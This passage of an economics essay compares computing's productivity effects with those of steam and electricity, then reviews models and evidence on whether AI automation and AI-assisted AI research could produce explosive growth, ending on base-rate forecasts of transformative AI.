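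Byrne and colleagues found that computing's contribution fell because firms were adding computing capital more slowly and efficiency in making the equipment was improving less quickly. Production had also moved abroad, and the share of American business output that came from making computers, communication equipment and chips fell by more than 70% from its peak in 2000. A faster chip designed in California and made in Taiwan can still help an American office, but the gain in manufacturing no longer counts towards American productivity. Some of the apparent slowdown in chips may not have been real, because the official price index seemed to miss much of the recent improvement in processors.

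### The figures for 2025 and 2026

American productivity has grown faster since the pandemic. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that, on official figures, output per hour outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The headline's 3.6% is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, which varies a lot from quarter to quarter. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The first official estimate for 2025 as a whole was also 2.2%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*.

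It is unclear whether AI caused this extra 0.7 points a year. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked a jump in productivity in the third quarter of 2025 to heavy business investment in AI, and ColoradoBiz reported economists as saying that AI investment was boosting output while hiring slowed. Both claims are about investment, and a boom in data centres can raise output per hour before AI has changed how anybody works. Growth accounting would record much of that gain as more capital per worker, as it did with the computers of the late 1990s.

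The forecasts suggest that the direct effect of using AI is still modest. *AI and Productivity* (Haskel, 2025) compares two estimates of what AI will add to total factor productivity. Daron Acemoglu's is 0.064 percentage points a year, and Gal and colleagues' is between 0.14 and 0.38. Acemoglu's figure is less than a tenth of the recent pick-up, and the upper figure from Gal and colleagues is about half of it. Both estimates describe what AI may add over years of adoption, so they don't measure how much it had added by 2026.

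The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of the acceleration. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates it to the beginning of 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, when hardly any firm had reorganised its work around such tools. AI may still have helped to sustain the faster growth.

The size of the pick-up is also less certain than it looks. Early in 2026 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged. Together with growth in the last quarter of 2025, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. That increase is three times the yearly gain Acemoglu expects from AI.

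### Steam, electricity and computing

A contribution of two thirds of a point a year sounds small for a technology that people rank with the steam engine. It looks different beside the steam engine's own figures, which Crafts calculated in the same format, for Britain in the case of steam and for the United States in the other two:

| | Period | Contribution to output growth (points a year) | As a percentage of growth in income per person |
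|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1760–1800 | 0.008 | 4% |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.012 | 2% |
| | 1830–1860 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Computing | 1974–1990 | 0.69 | 30% |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 | 55% |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

Steam added almost nothing to productivity during the decades usually called the Industrial Revolution. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam didn't supply as much power in Britain as waterwheels until 1830. An earlier study that Crafts cites estimated that British national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

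The reason was mainly cost. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Engines that worked at high pressure burned far less coal, but mills couldn't use them economically until boilers improved in the 1840s. The yearly cost then fell to £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

Crafts uses those prices to calculate how much the country saved, and from that the contribution to growth. Between 1870 and 1910, the cost of a horsepower fell by £3.90 after adjusting for inflation, and Britain was using about 9.66 million horsepower in 1910. The saving was therefore about £38 million, or 1.8% of national income, which is 0.05 percentage points a year over the forty years. He adds 0.09 points for the growing number of engines and 0.07 for railways.

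Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker, including railways, peaked at 0.38 percentage points a year in 1850–1870. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), the published version of this work, puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Steam's contribution never matched that of computing in 1974–1990, the period in which Solow remarked that the computer age didn't show up in the productivity statistics.

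The yearly contributions in Crafts's 2003 figures add up to a rise of about 23% in British output per worker from steam over the 150 years to 1910, and about 31% in American output per hour from computing over the 28 years to 2001. Part of the difference arises because American price indexes for computers allow for improvements in quality, while no comparable index exists for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to computing's contribution. Without it, the two totals are roughly equal, so computing may have added about as much in 28 years as steam did in 150.

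The comparison with electricity is closer and depends on spillovers. Crafts used David and Wright's estimate that electric motors, by allowing better factory layouts, added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so this added roughly 0.7 points a year to national productivity growth. Without this spillover, electricity's contribution in its best decade would have been only about 0.3 points. The computing figures include no spillovers because nobody had measured them convincingly. One study of American industries between 1974 and 1991 found no clear effect of computer investment on total factor productivity.

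In 1830, steam was adding about a hundredth of a percentage point a year to growth, and an economist with perfect data might reasonably have dismissed it. A small measured contribution is therefore weak evidence that a technology will stay unimportant. This argument is less applicable to computing than it seems. Steam contributed little because engines and railways were a tiny part of the economy, whereas computing earned 6.3% of American business income by 1996–2001, more than steam engines and railways together earned in Britain between 1870 and 1910. For a few years, computing's contribution to growth was also large.

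If steam added at most 0.38 points a year, it did not by itself cause the growth that makes industry a transition. Crafts calls it misconceived to attribute nineteenth-century British growth mainly to steam. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was "the invention of a new method of invention", which raised technological progress in the long run. Growth accounting can't easily measure this effect. It counts the work of steam engines as steam's contribution, but not the later machines that engineers designed using what they had learned from building those engines.

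### Gordon's case against computing

Gordon has argued since 2000 that computing matters less than the inventions of the late nineteenth century, including electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and sewers, chemicals and medicines, and the telephone and related technologies. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) he describes how these inventions changed nearly everything an American household did between 1870 and 1970. Families stopped carrying water and coal into the house and waste out of it. They could travel faster than a horse, keep food cold, and expect their infants to live. Since 1970, he argues, progress has come mainly in entertainment, communication and information processing, while kitchens, cars and aeroplanes have changed much less.

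Many of the older gains could also happen only once. Travel, for example, sped up from the horse to the jet airliner and then stopped getting faster.

His growth figures fit this account. American output per hour rose by 2.8% a year between 1920 and 1970 and by 1.6% between 1970 and 2014. Total factor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year in the earlier period, then by about 0.6% until 1994, about 1.0% in the following decade, and 0.4% after that. On this record, computing raised productivity growth for only about a decade, and to about half the average rate for the fifty years before 1970.

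In a 2012 paper, Gordon asked readers to choose between two options. They could keep everything invented up to 2002, including a laptop and the web, or have all the later inventions as well but give up running water and indoor toilets. Nearly everyone chooses to keep the plumbing. The test is lopsided, because it compares all of modern plumbing with ten years of gadgets. A fairer test would remove every computer since 1947, including those that run banks, hospitals, power grids and the pumps that supply the water. People might still choose the plumbing, but the decision would be harder.

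Crafts puts computing level with electricity or ahead of it. This is compatible with Gordon's view, because Gordon compares computing with a whole group of inventions that arrived together, and electricity was only one of them. ITIF (2018), an American think tank, says that computing has provided more than half of US productivity growth since the late twentieth century, and cites a study in which electricity and the internal combustion engine together provided 30% between 1899 and 1941. But a technology's share also rises when other sources of growth slow down. In the table for 1974 to 2001, everything except computing added only about two thirds of a percentage point a year. Computing supplied so much of the total partly because, as Gordon says, the older inventions had already delivered most of their gains.

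### Do the statistics miss free goods?

A common reply to Gordon is that national accounts leave out the best things computing provides. Search engines and online maps are free to use, so they add little to measured output beyond the advertising they sell.

In their 2019 study, *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to value digital services by asking thousands of Americans to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for a period in return for payment. The median amount people required to give up a service for a year was about $17,500 for search engines, $8,400 for email and $3,600 for digital maps. For Facebook, the median was around $40 to $50 a month. Some participants faced a real chance of having to give up Facebook and collect the money.

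The very large answers are hard to take literally, since $17,500 was more than half of a typical American adult's yearly income. People asked about losing every search engine may imagine losing their jobs, because their colleagues and competitors would still have search engines. When other researchers paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, the participants reported being slightly happier, so the amount they had demanded was a doubtful measure of what Facebook did for them.

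Even if the surveys are roughly right, free goods would explain the slowdown after 2004 only if the unmeasured gains grew much faster after that date than before it. Chad Syverson tested this in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). Growth in output per hour had fallen from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in the following decade. If growth had continued at the earlier pace, the United States would have produced about $3 trillion more in 2015, or over $9,000 per person.

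Syverson used four tests to look for that missing $3 trillion of output. Productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, but the slowdown was no larger in those that used or produced more digital technology. Available estimates of the internet's value to consumers fell far short of $3 trillion. For the digital industries to account for the missing output, their true growth would have had to be several times the official figure. National income did exceed national output, as it would if firms were paying staff to make things they gave away, but the gap opened before the slowdown and came from high profits rather than wages.

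The later surveys produced much larger values than the estimates Syverson used, and $17,500 for each adult would be enough to cover the whole $3 trillion. But Americans were already using web search and email in 2004, so much of that value belongs to the period of fast growth. In a separate paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting Facebook, which came later, would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to growth. Closing a gap of 1.5 points would take at least fourteen services that each added as much as Facebook.

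Earlier statistics also missed much. National accounts did not measure the value to parents of fewer children dying of typhoid, and De Long's remark about goods invented since 1800 applies to refrigerators as much as to websites. Free digital goods are therefore a good reason to think that life has improved more than output figures show, but they are weak evidence that the improvement has sped up.

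### Unmeasured investment

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson make a different argument about measurement in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They treat the work of adapting a firm to a new technology as an investment, but the accounts mostly record it as a cost that produces no asset.

In the earlier example, a firm moved ten of its hundred workers off production to prepare for a new system. If statisticians counted what those ten produced as new capital, worth as much as the goods they would otherwise have made, the firm's output would stay at 100 units a day and its productivity would not fall. When output later rises to 120, part of the increase is a return on that capital. Because statisticians never recorded the capital, they attribute the whole increase to efficiency. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later.

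Michael Kiley, an economist at the Federal Reserve, had included a similar effect in a growth account in 1999. He assumed that every burst of computer buying disrupts a firm's normal work, and calculated that computers had reduced American growth since the mid-1970s. He expected them to add about half a percentage point a year once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel thought he had exaggerated, because the cost of training and support does not go away when a system is mature. Productivity kept growing quickly for several years after the technology boom collapsed in 2000, as the J-curve would predict.

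Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the hidden investment from share prices. They looked at how far firms' stock market values exceeded their recorded assets. If the gap was larger in firms with more computers and software, they treated it as a sign of unrecorded capital that goes with the technology. They estimated that total factor productivity in the United States was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017.

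Share prices also reflect market power and optimism, so these figures may be too high. Even if they are right, they do not eliminate the slowdown. A gap that widens from 11.3% to 15.9% over thirteen years adds about 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth. The gap was also widening before 2004, so the correction raises growth before the slowdown as well as during it. The J-curve explains Solow's puzzle in the 1980s more persuasively than it explains the slowdown after 2004.

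### Gains still to come

Computing may raise productivity growth again, as it did in the decade after 1995. The history of electricity offers some encouragement, beyond David's case of the slow switch to electric motors. Syverson pointed out to Byrne and colleagues that productivity growth rose for about a decade after electrification took hold, slowed, and then rose again.

In 2013, Byrne and colleagues expected output per hour to grow by about 1.8% a year, and thought 2.5% was possible if faster improvement in computing prompted more invention elsewhere. Growth stayed below both figures for the rest of that decade but has been between them since the end of 2019. The optimists were therefore at least partly right, although the faster growth came later than they might have hoped.

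The history of steam weakens the argument that computing's main gains are delayed. Crafts puts the lag between the technology and its largest effect at 80 to 100 years for steam and about 40 for electricity. The productivity revival of 1995 came only about 25 years after the microprocessor, and he thought economists should have been surprised at how quickly computing raised productivity. If the main gains are still ahead, there must be a second gain larger than the first. That could happen, but most people who now expect one expect it from AI. They are predicting what machines will be able to do, while the delay argument is about how long firms take to learn to use the machines they have.

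### The growth rate

American output per hour grew by about 2.25% a year from 1889 to 2012, according to Byrne and colleagues. Growth was slower than that for the first two decades after the microprocessor, faster for about nine years, and slower again for the next fifteen. Since 2019 it has been 2.2% a year, which some people credit to AI but which is almost the same as the 1889–2012 average.

Computing has made Americans considerably richer than they would otherwise have been, unless firms would have spent the money on something equally good. But productivity growth has stayed within its old range. The growth rate of world output roughly tripled in the nineteenth century, on De Long's figures. If computing had done the same to productivity growth in the United States, which adopted it first, output per hour there would now be growing by nearly 7% a year. It grew by a little under 3% a year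 in the best years of the computer age so far.

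## How AI could raise growth, and what could hold it back

Computing has left economic growth within its old range, and AI could do the same. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology like electricity or the digital computer. He notes that such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but slowly and in stages. If AI eventually replaced human labour in most domains, he expects the change would be unusually profound, with the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions as its closest parallels.

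### Workers that an economy can build

Replacing labour matters so much because an economy can use part of its output to build more machines, but it can't use it to add workers in the same way now that higher incomes no longer lead families to have more children. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, point out that no other input is both so important to production and so hard to expand by investing. Electricity and earlier computers made workers more productive but did not remove this limit.

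AI that could do nearly every job would remove the limit, because firms could build more of it. Some of this AI would do research, which would restore the old loop between output and ideas. According to Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, even models designed to explain steady modern growth usually predict explosive growth once machines can substitute closely for people. Investment alone could keep growth going if new machines didn't need workers to operate them.

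To see when growth would accelerate, suppose an economy adds 1% to every input it can build. Output rises directly by β%. The extra research also produces new ideas, which in the long run raise output by a further r%. Growth speeds up over time if

β + r > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take r = 0.32 from a study of American productivity that found ideas getting harder to find. Today the inputs an economy can build are mostly capital, which has a weight of about one third in production. This makes β about one third and r + β about 0.65, so growth based on reinvestment alone would fade. If the economy could build its workers too, β would be close to 1, r + β would be about 1.32, and growth would accelerate. It would accelerate even if β were only 0.7. Land and other inputs that nobody can build would need a weight of about a third in production to prevent this.

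Growth could also become explosive without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. In a simple model with fixed technology, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30% a year when the cost of one AI worker is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 prices, enough hardware to match that cost about $15,000, and investing 20% of output, an ordinary rate for a rich country, would be enough. But the brain may do ten times as much computing. An AI worker would then cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced.

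The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies and assumes that a rush to buy chips wouldn't raise their price. Adding AI workers is also not quite like adding people, because when the population doubles, there are twice as many customers for the same kinds of goods. If AI workers buy nothing for themselves, the existing people have to consume far more each. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that this requires no new technology at first, since raising everyone to the living standard of their country's richest residents would already multiply output many times over.

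### The tasks that remain

These models assume that AI can do nearly everything. How much does it matter if some tasks still need people? Let a be the share of tasks that AI takes over, x productivity in those tasks, and z productivity in the rest. A simple formula for output is

output = 1 / (a/x + (1 − a)/z)

Both kinds of task start with a productivity of 1, so output starts at 1. As x increases without limit, a/x approaches zero and output approaches 1/(1 − a). If AI does 30% of tasks, the limit is about 1.43 times the starting output, however much better the AI gets. If it does 90%, the limit is 10 times.

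If calculating and record-keeping made up 3% of all tasks, making them free would raise output by about 3%. The formula limits the gain because it treats tasks as complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others. There was no such limit in the earlier example of a household that always spends 3% of its income on computing.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied this kind of bottleneck in a paper that treats AI as the latest form of automation. According to descriptions of the paper by Erdil and Besiroglu and by Jones and Tonetti (2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*), growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but it can stay modest even when automation is almost complete. The reason is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol: as automated goods get cheaper, a growing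 share of spending goes to whatever machines can't yet do.

Suppose AI takes over 2% of the *remaining* tasks each year and does them at almost no cost. The share left to people shrinks by 2% a year, so under the formula output grows by about 2% a year indefinitely. After a century machines do 87% of all tasks, but growth is no faster than at the start.

The result is very different if AI takes over one percentage point of *all* tasks each year:

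| Share already automated | Output, if workers stay in the same tasks | Growth when AI takes over the next 1% of all tasks | Output, if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.4% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.0% | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 11% | 100 |
| 96% | 25 | 33% | 625 |

For half a century, growth in the third column would look normal. It passes 30% only when people are left with about 4% of the original tasks. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses the example of an aircraft's crew to show why the last step matters so much. Output per pilot doubles when the crew falls from two to one, and becomes infinite when it falls from one to zero.

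The last column shows an effect the basic formula leaves out. When AI takes over 90% of tasks, the people who did them can move to the other 10%. Each remaining task then has ten times as many workers, so output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu use this result to argue that even partial automation could bring explosive growth for a while. A hundredfold rise over ten years would be growth of 58% a year.

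How much the bottleneck limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. The formula assumes an elasticity of one half. With an elasticity of one third, automating 90% of tasks and moving the workers to the remaining tasks raises output 32-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States, and think an elasticity of one third or lower is implausible. But estimates based on past machinery may be a poor guide to how well AI could make up for a shortage of surgeons or judges.

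### Weak links in past automation

Jones and Tonetti looked for these bottlenecks, which they call weak links, in American industry since 1950. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when the costs become equal. A firm therefore gains nothing at the moment it switches, but it gains afterwards because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers.

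They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. In the private business sector, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. A tractor that gets better every year is worth much less if people still have to harvest everything by hand.

The figure is only as reliable as their record of which tasks firms automated and when. No statistical agency keeps such a record, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to compile theirs. They call this measurement "heroic". They also assumed that firms automate tasks where labour is unusually expensive. Their paper is preliminary. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's share of past economic growth at only around half.

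Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the past pattern of automation across the whole business sector, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been much faster, output in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Even then, growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

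Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses research to illustrate the problem. A computer can invert a matrix, a standard operation in algebra, almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring some dangers sooner, because someone who wants to damage a financial system needs to break only one part of it.

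Others think Jones and Tonetti rely too heavily on the past. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes production bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario. It expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

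Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that tasks are complements, so that assumption can't explain why they expect so much more growth. The larger difference is in how productive they assume machines are after taking over a task. Jones and Tonetti's machines start out no cheaper than the workers they replace and improve gradually, while Erdil and Besiroglu's become almost limitlessly productive. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that assuming such high productivity can mislead. They estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the human workforce, so AI that could do every job would have increased the supply of labour by only a few per cent until manufacturers built many more chips.

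### Acemoglu's estimate for the next decade

Daron Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity, which he made in 2024, assumes much less automation. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving in each. He assumed that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, that firms would find it profitable to use it in 23% of those within ten years, and that doing so would cut their total cost by about 14%:

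0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

This is a 0.66% rise in total factor productivity over a decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these choices and calculated a rise of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

An estimate like Acemoglu's, which multiplies three numbers, can easily change tenfold, because doubling each number raises the result eightfold. His numbers were reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, which helped with writing and customer service but could do little unsupervised. His estimate leaves out both rapid improvement in AI and AI that does research, so it is a poor guide to either. If AI never offered more than the tools of 2023, it would be a modest addition to the computing wave.

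### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus looked for signs of explosive growth in existing data. He defined a "singularity" as the point when growth exceeds 20% a year. In his model, this happens if producers can easily substitute computers and software for other inputs, which requires an elasticity of substitution above 1. In one simulation, he set the elasticity at 1.25, kept the number of workers constant and let computing capital improve by 10% a year. Growth rose beyond the range of his chart after about seventy years. Wages also soared, because output was so enormous that even workers' tiny share of it was large.

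He began with consumer spending. If people spent a growing share of their income on the goods whose prices fell fastest, rapid progress in those goods would raise overall growth. He examined 89 categories of American spending since 1929 and found that the share spent on these goods shrank slightly, which slowed growth in consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

He then ran six tests on production:

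| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found in the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
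| Information technology is a growing share of capital | Yes, mostly through software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from computing appear in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

For the two positive results, he extended the trend to estimate how far away the singularity was. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital earns about 80% of national income. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100. The share of information technology in the capital stock would take more than a century to get there.

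These tests are good evidence that computing up to about 2014 had not begun an economic explosion. They are weaker evidence about the future because they assume that machines take over work gradually. If AI became able to do most jobs within a few years, capital's share could jump, and a straight line through the old data would not predict it. A rising capital share may also have nothing to do with computers. Some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement errors.

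### Land, laws and human preferences

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, assuming that AI can do most or all of what people do. One is that cars, electricity, aeroplanes and computers never accelerated growth in the richest countries. They accept this as a good reason to doubt that most new technologies, including fusion power, would do so, but think AI is an exception because it could let an economy build more labour. This depends on AI being able to replace people, and until it can, computing is the natural comparison.

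Land and energy leave room for a period of explosive growth, though they look like harder limits. Cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land, and people use roughly a thousandth of the energy that arrives from the sun. Even if production never became more efficient, output could grow about a hundredfold before land ran out. At 30% a year that would take about 17 years, so land might end explosive growth fairly soon.

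Regulation could do more to stop AI from raising growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI will be more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties, than nuclear power, which governments successfully restricted. Their reason is that a country that gave up AI would lose so much wealth and military strength. They also cite Britain's attempts to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got around the bans, and Britain had repealed them by the 1840s. I would give that precedent little weight in a forecast, since Britain wanted to keep a useful technology from its rivals, whereas governments might restrict AI because they feared it.

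Automation might also take a long time, especially for physical work. If output rose 10,000-fold over eighty years, it would grow by about 12% a year. That is below the usual threshold for explosive growth but four times the present rate, and most people would readily call it a transition. Erdil and Besiroglu expect delays of thirty to forty years at most, which would bring growth close to 30%.

People may keep some tasks because customers prefer it. Computers have played better chess than people for decades, yet audiences still prefer to watch human champions. Customers may also want human teachers or therapists. Unreliable AI may need human supervisors too. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even if people kept a quarter of all tasks, and those tasks were hard to do without, output could still grow eightfold. That growth would be explosive only if it happened quickly enough.

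They judge each of the nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth on its own. But taking the objections together, they think explosive growth this century is only about as likely as not, even if AI can do nearly all human work. Davidson also thinks explosive growth is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too, as population growth slows.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

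Research on AI is the place to look for early signs of the loop, because it is mostly done on computers by the companies with the best AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three effects:

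(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing power to reach the same ability. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and effort to triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%, because that much extra effort would raise efficiency by about 15% and the index by roughly another point.

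They estimate the actual figure at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was close to zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold rise over 16 points is growth of about 9% a point. To reach the 15% threshold, they would have needed to become more than nine times as productive.

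The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because it comes from employees' own estimates. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so making engineers four times as productive would not quadruple research. For both reasons, the loop is probably weaker than the calculation implies.

But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, employs two of the economists who wrote the paper. In a note on it, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid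 acceleration.

AI companies' own figures show AI use rising very quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its staff once copied short pieces of code from chatbots but now use agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) to write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its AI's decisions about what to do next in a project with those of its researchers. The AI's decision was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

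OpenAI says the share of its research computing that goes to coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on these agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. This is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful. However, the figures don't measure how much the research has improved, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

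An independent test by METR produced more modest results. It used a public contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. It then budgeted up to $10,000 for each of six AI models to improve on a record from March 2026, but they made only small contributions.

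This may be because people had already made the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest to people. The robot is useful in a new orchard but adds little where people have already picked the low apples.

Bottlenecks can also appear within AI research. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI reduces the computing power needed for one of them to almost zero. Training then becomes only about twice as efficient, for the same reason that output was limited when people kept half of all tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be best at steps where it can check the result quickly, which could produce a spurt of progress that ends when the other steps hold it back.

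They also warn that AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most other work. A survey they cite of over 5,000 executives gives this worry some support, since nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. But the survey isn't conclusive, because steam and electricity also had little effect at first.

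Much of AI's past progress came from using more computing power, which AI can't supply by improving algorithms alone. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Better AI could sustain that growth by earning the money to buy more chips, as it already does for individual companies. But chips also need power stations and buildings, and Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

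### Computing as preparation

If AI does replace most labour, historians may treat the decades since 1947 as the beginning of that transition. The best argument for this view is based on the falling cost of an AI worker in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. If the hardware needed to match a human brain costs $150,000, it is too expensive for explosive growth. But they cite an estimate that the price of a given amount of computing halves about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same hardware would cost about $9,400 after ten years, well below the $15,000 at which an ordinary rate of investment is enough for explosive growth.

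On this account, decades of falling computing prices could matter enormously but hardly show in the growth figures until AI workers became both capable and cheap. Computing also produced the chips that run AI, and it put online much of the text AI systems learn from. Other technologies, such as electricity, were necessary too, but computing is more closely connected to the transition because its price largely determines what an AI worker costs.

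Jones and Tonetti's work suggests that computing is a large part of an automation process that began long before the transistor. Combine harvesters and welding robots also moved tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines that improve faster. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this process accounts for most American productivity growth since 1950. AI would mark a break only if it could take over the tasks that have always been left to people, including deciding what to do next.

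## Using the comparison to forecast transformative AI

Nobody knows whether or when AI will be able to take over those last tasks. A forecaster can still estimate a starting probability from how often transitions have happened, without considering the technology itself. The calculation is simple, but the result varies several hundredfold depending on the unit of time.

### Years and doublings

Our species is about 300,000 years old and has been through two transitions, farming and industry. Two transitions in 3,000 centuries implies a chance of about 0.07% per century, so on this count a transition in the next hundred years is very unlikely.

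Counting doublings of world output gives a very different picture. Hanson's hunting, farming and industrial modes added 8.9, 7.6 and 9.2 doublings up to 2000, and output has doubled about once more since then. That makes roughly 27 doublings and two transitions, or a chance of 7.4% per doubling. At 3% growth, output doubles every 23 years, so a century contains about 4.3 doublings. The chance of at least one transition is then

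1 − (1 − 2/27)^4.3 = 28%

(Hanson's hunting mode goes back two million years. Starting with our own species would remove some doublings and raise the chance.)

Both calculations use the same two events, but they differ because foraging took up about 96% of the 300,000 years and no more than a third of the doublings. Someone who counts years assumes that a century of foraging, with few people and hardly any new tools, was as likely to produce a transition as the twentieth century. That is hard to believe if transitions come from people inventing things.

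Counting doublings has problems of its own. Output doubles quickly today because of industry, so the method partly treats the last transition as a reason to expect another. The result also depends on how fast output grows. At 1% a year, a century would contain only 1.4 doublings, and the chance would fall to about 10%. With only two past transitions to count, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate gives a chance of between 4% and 69% a century. These figures cover a transition from any cause, so the chance of one caused by AI must be lower.

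### Semi-informative priors

A prior is the probability a forecaster starts from before looking at the detailed evidence. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) built one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much labour and computing power the field has used and whether it has succeeded. He then asked what this person should believe in 2021 about the chance of AGI.

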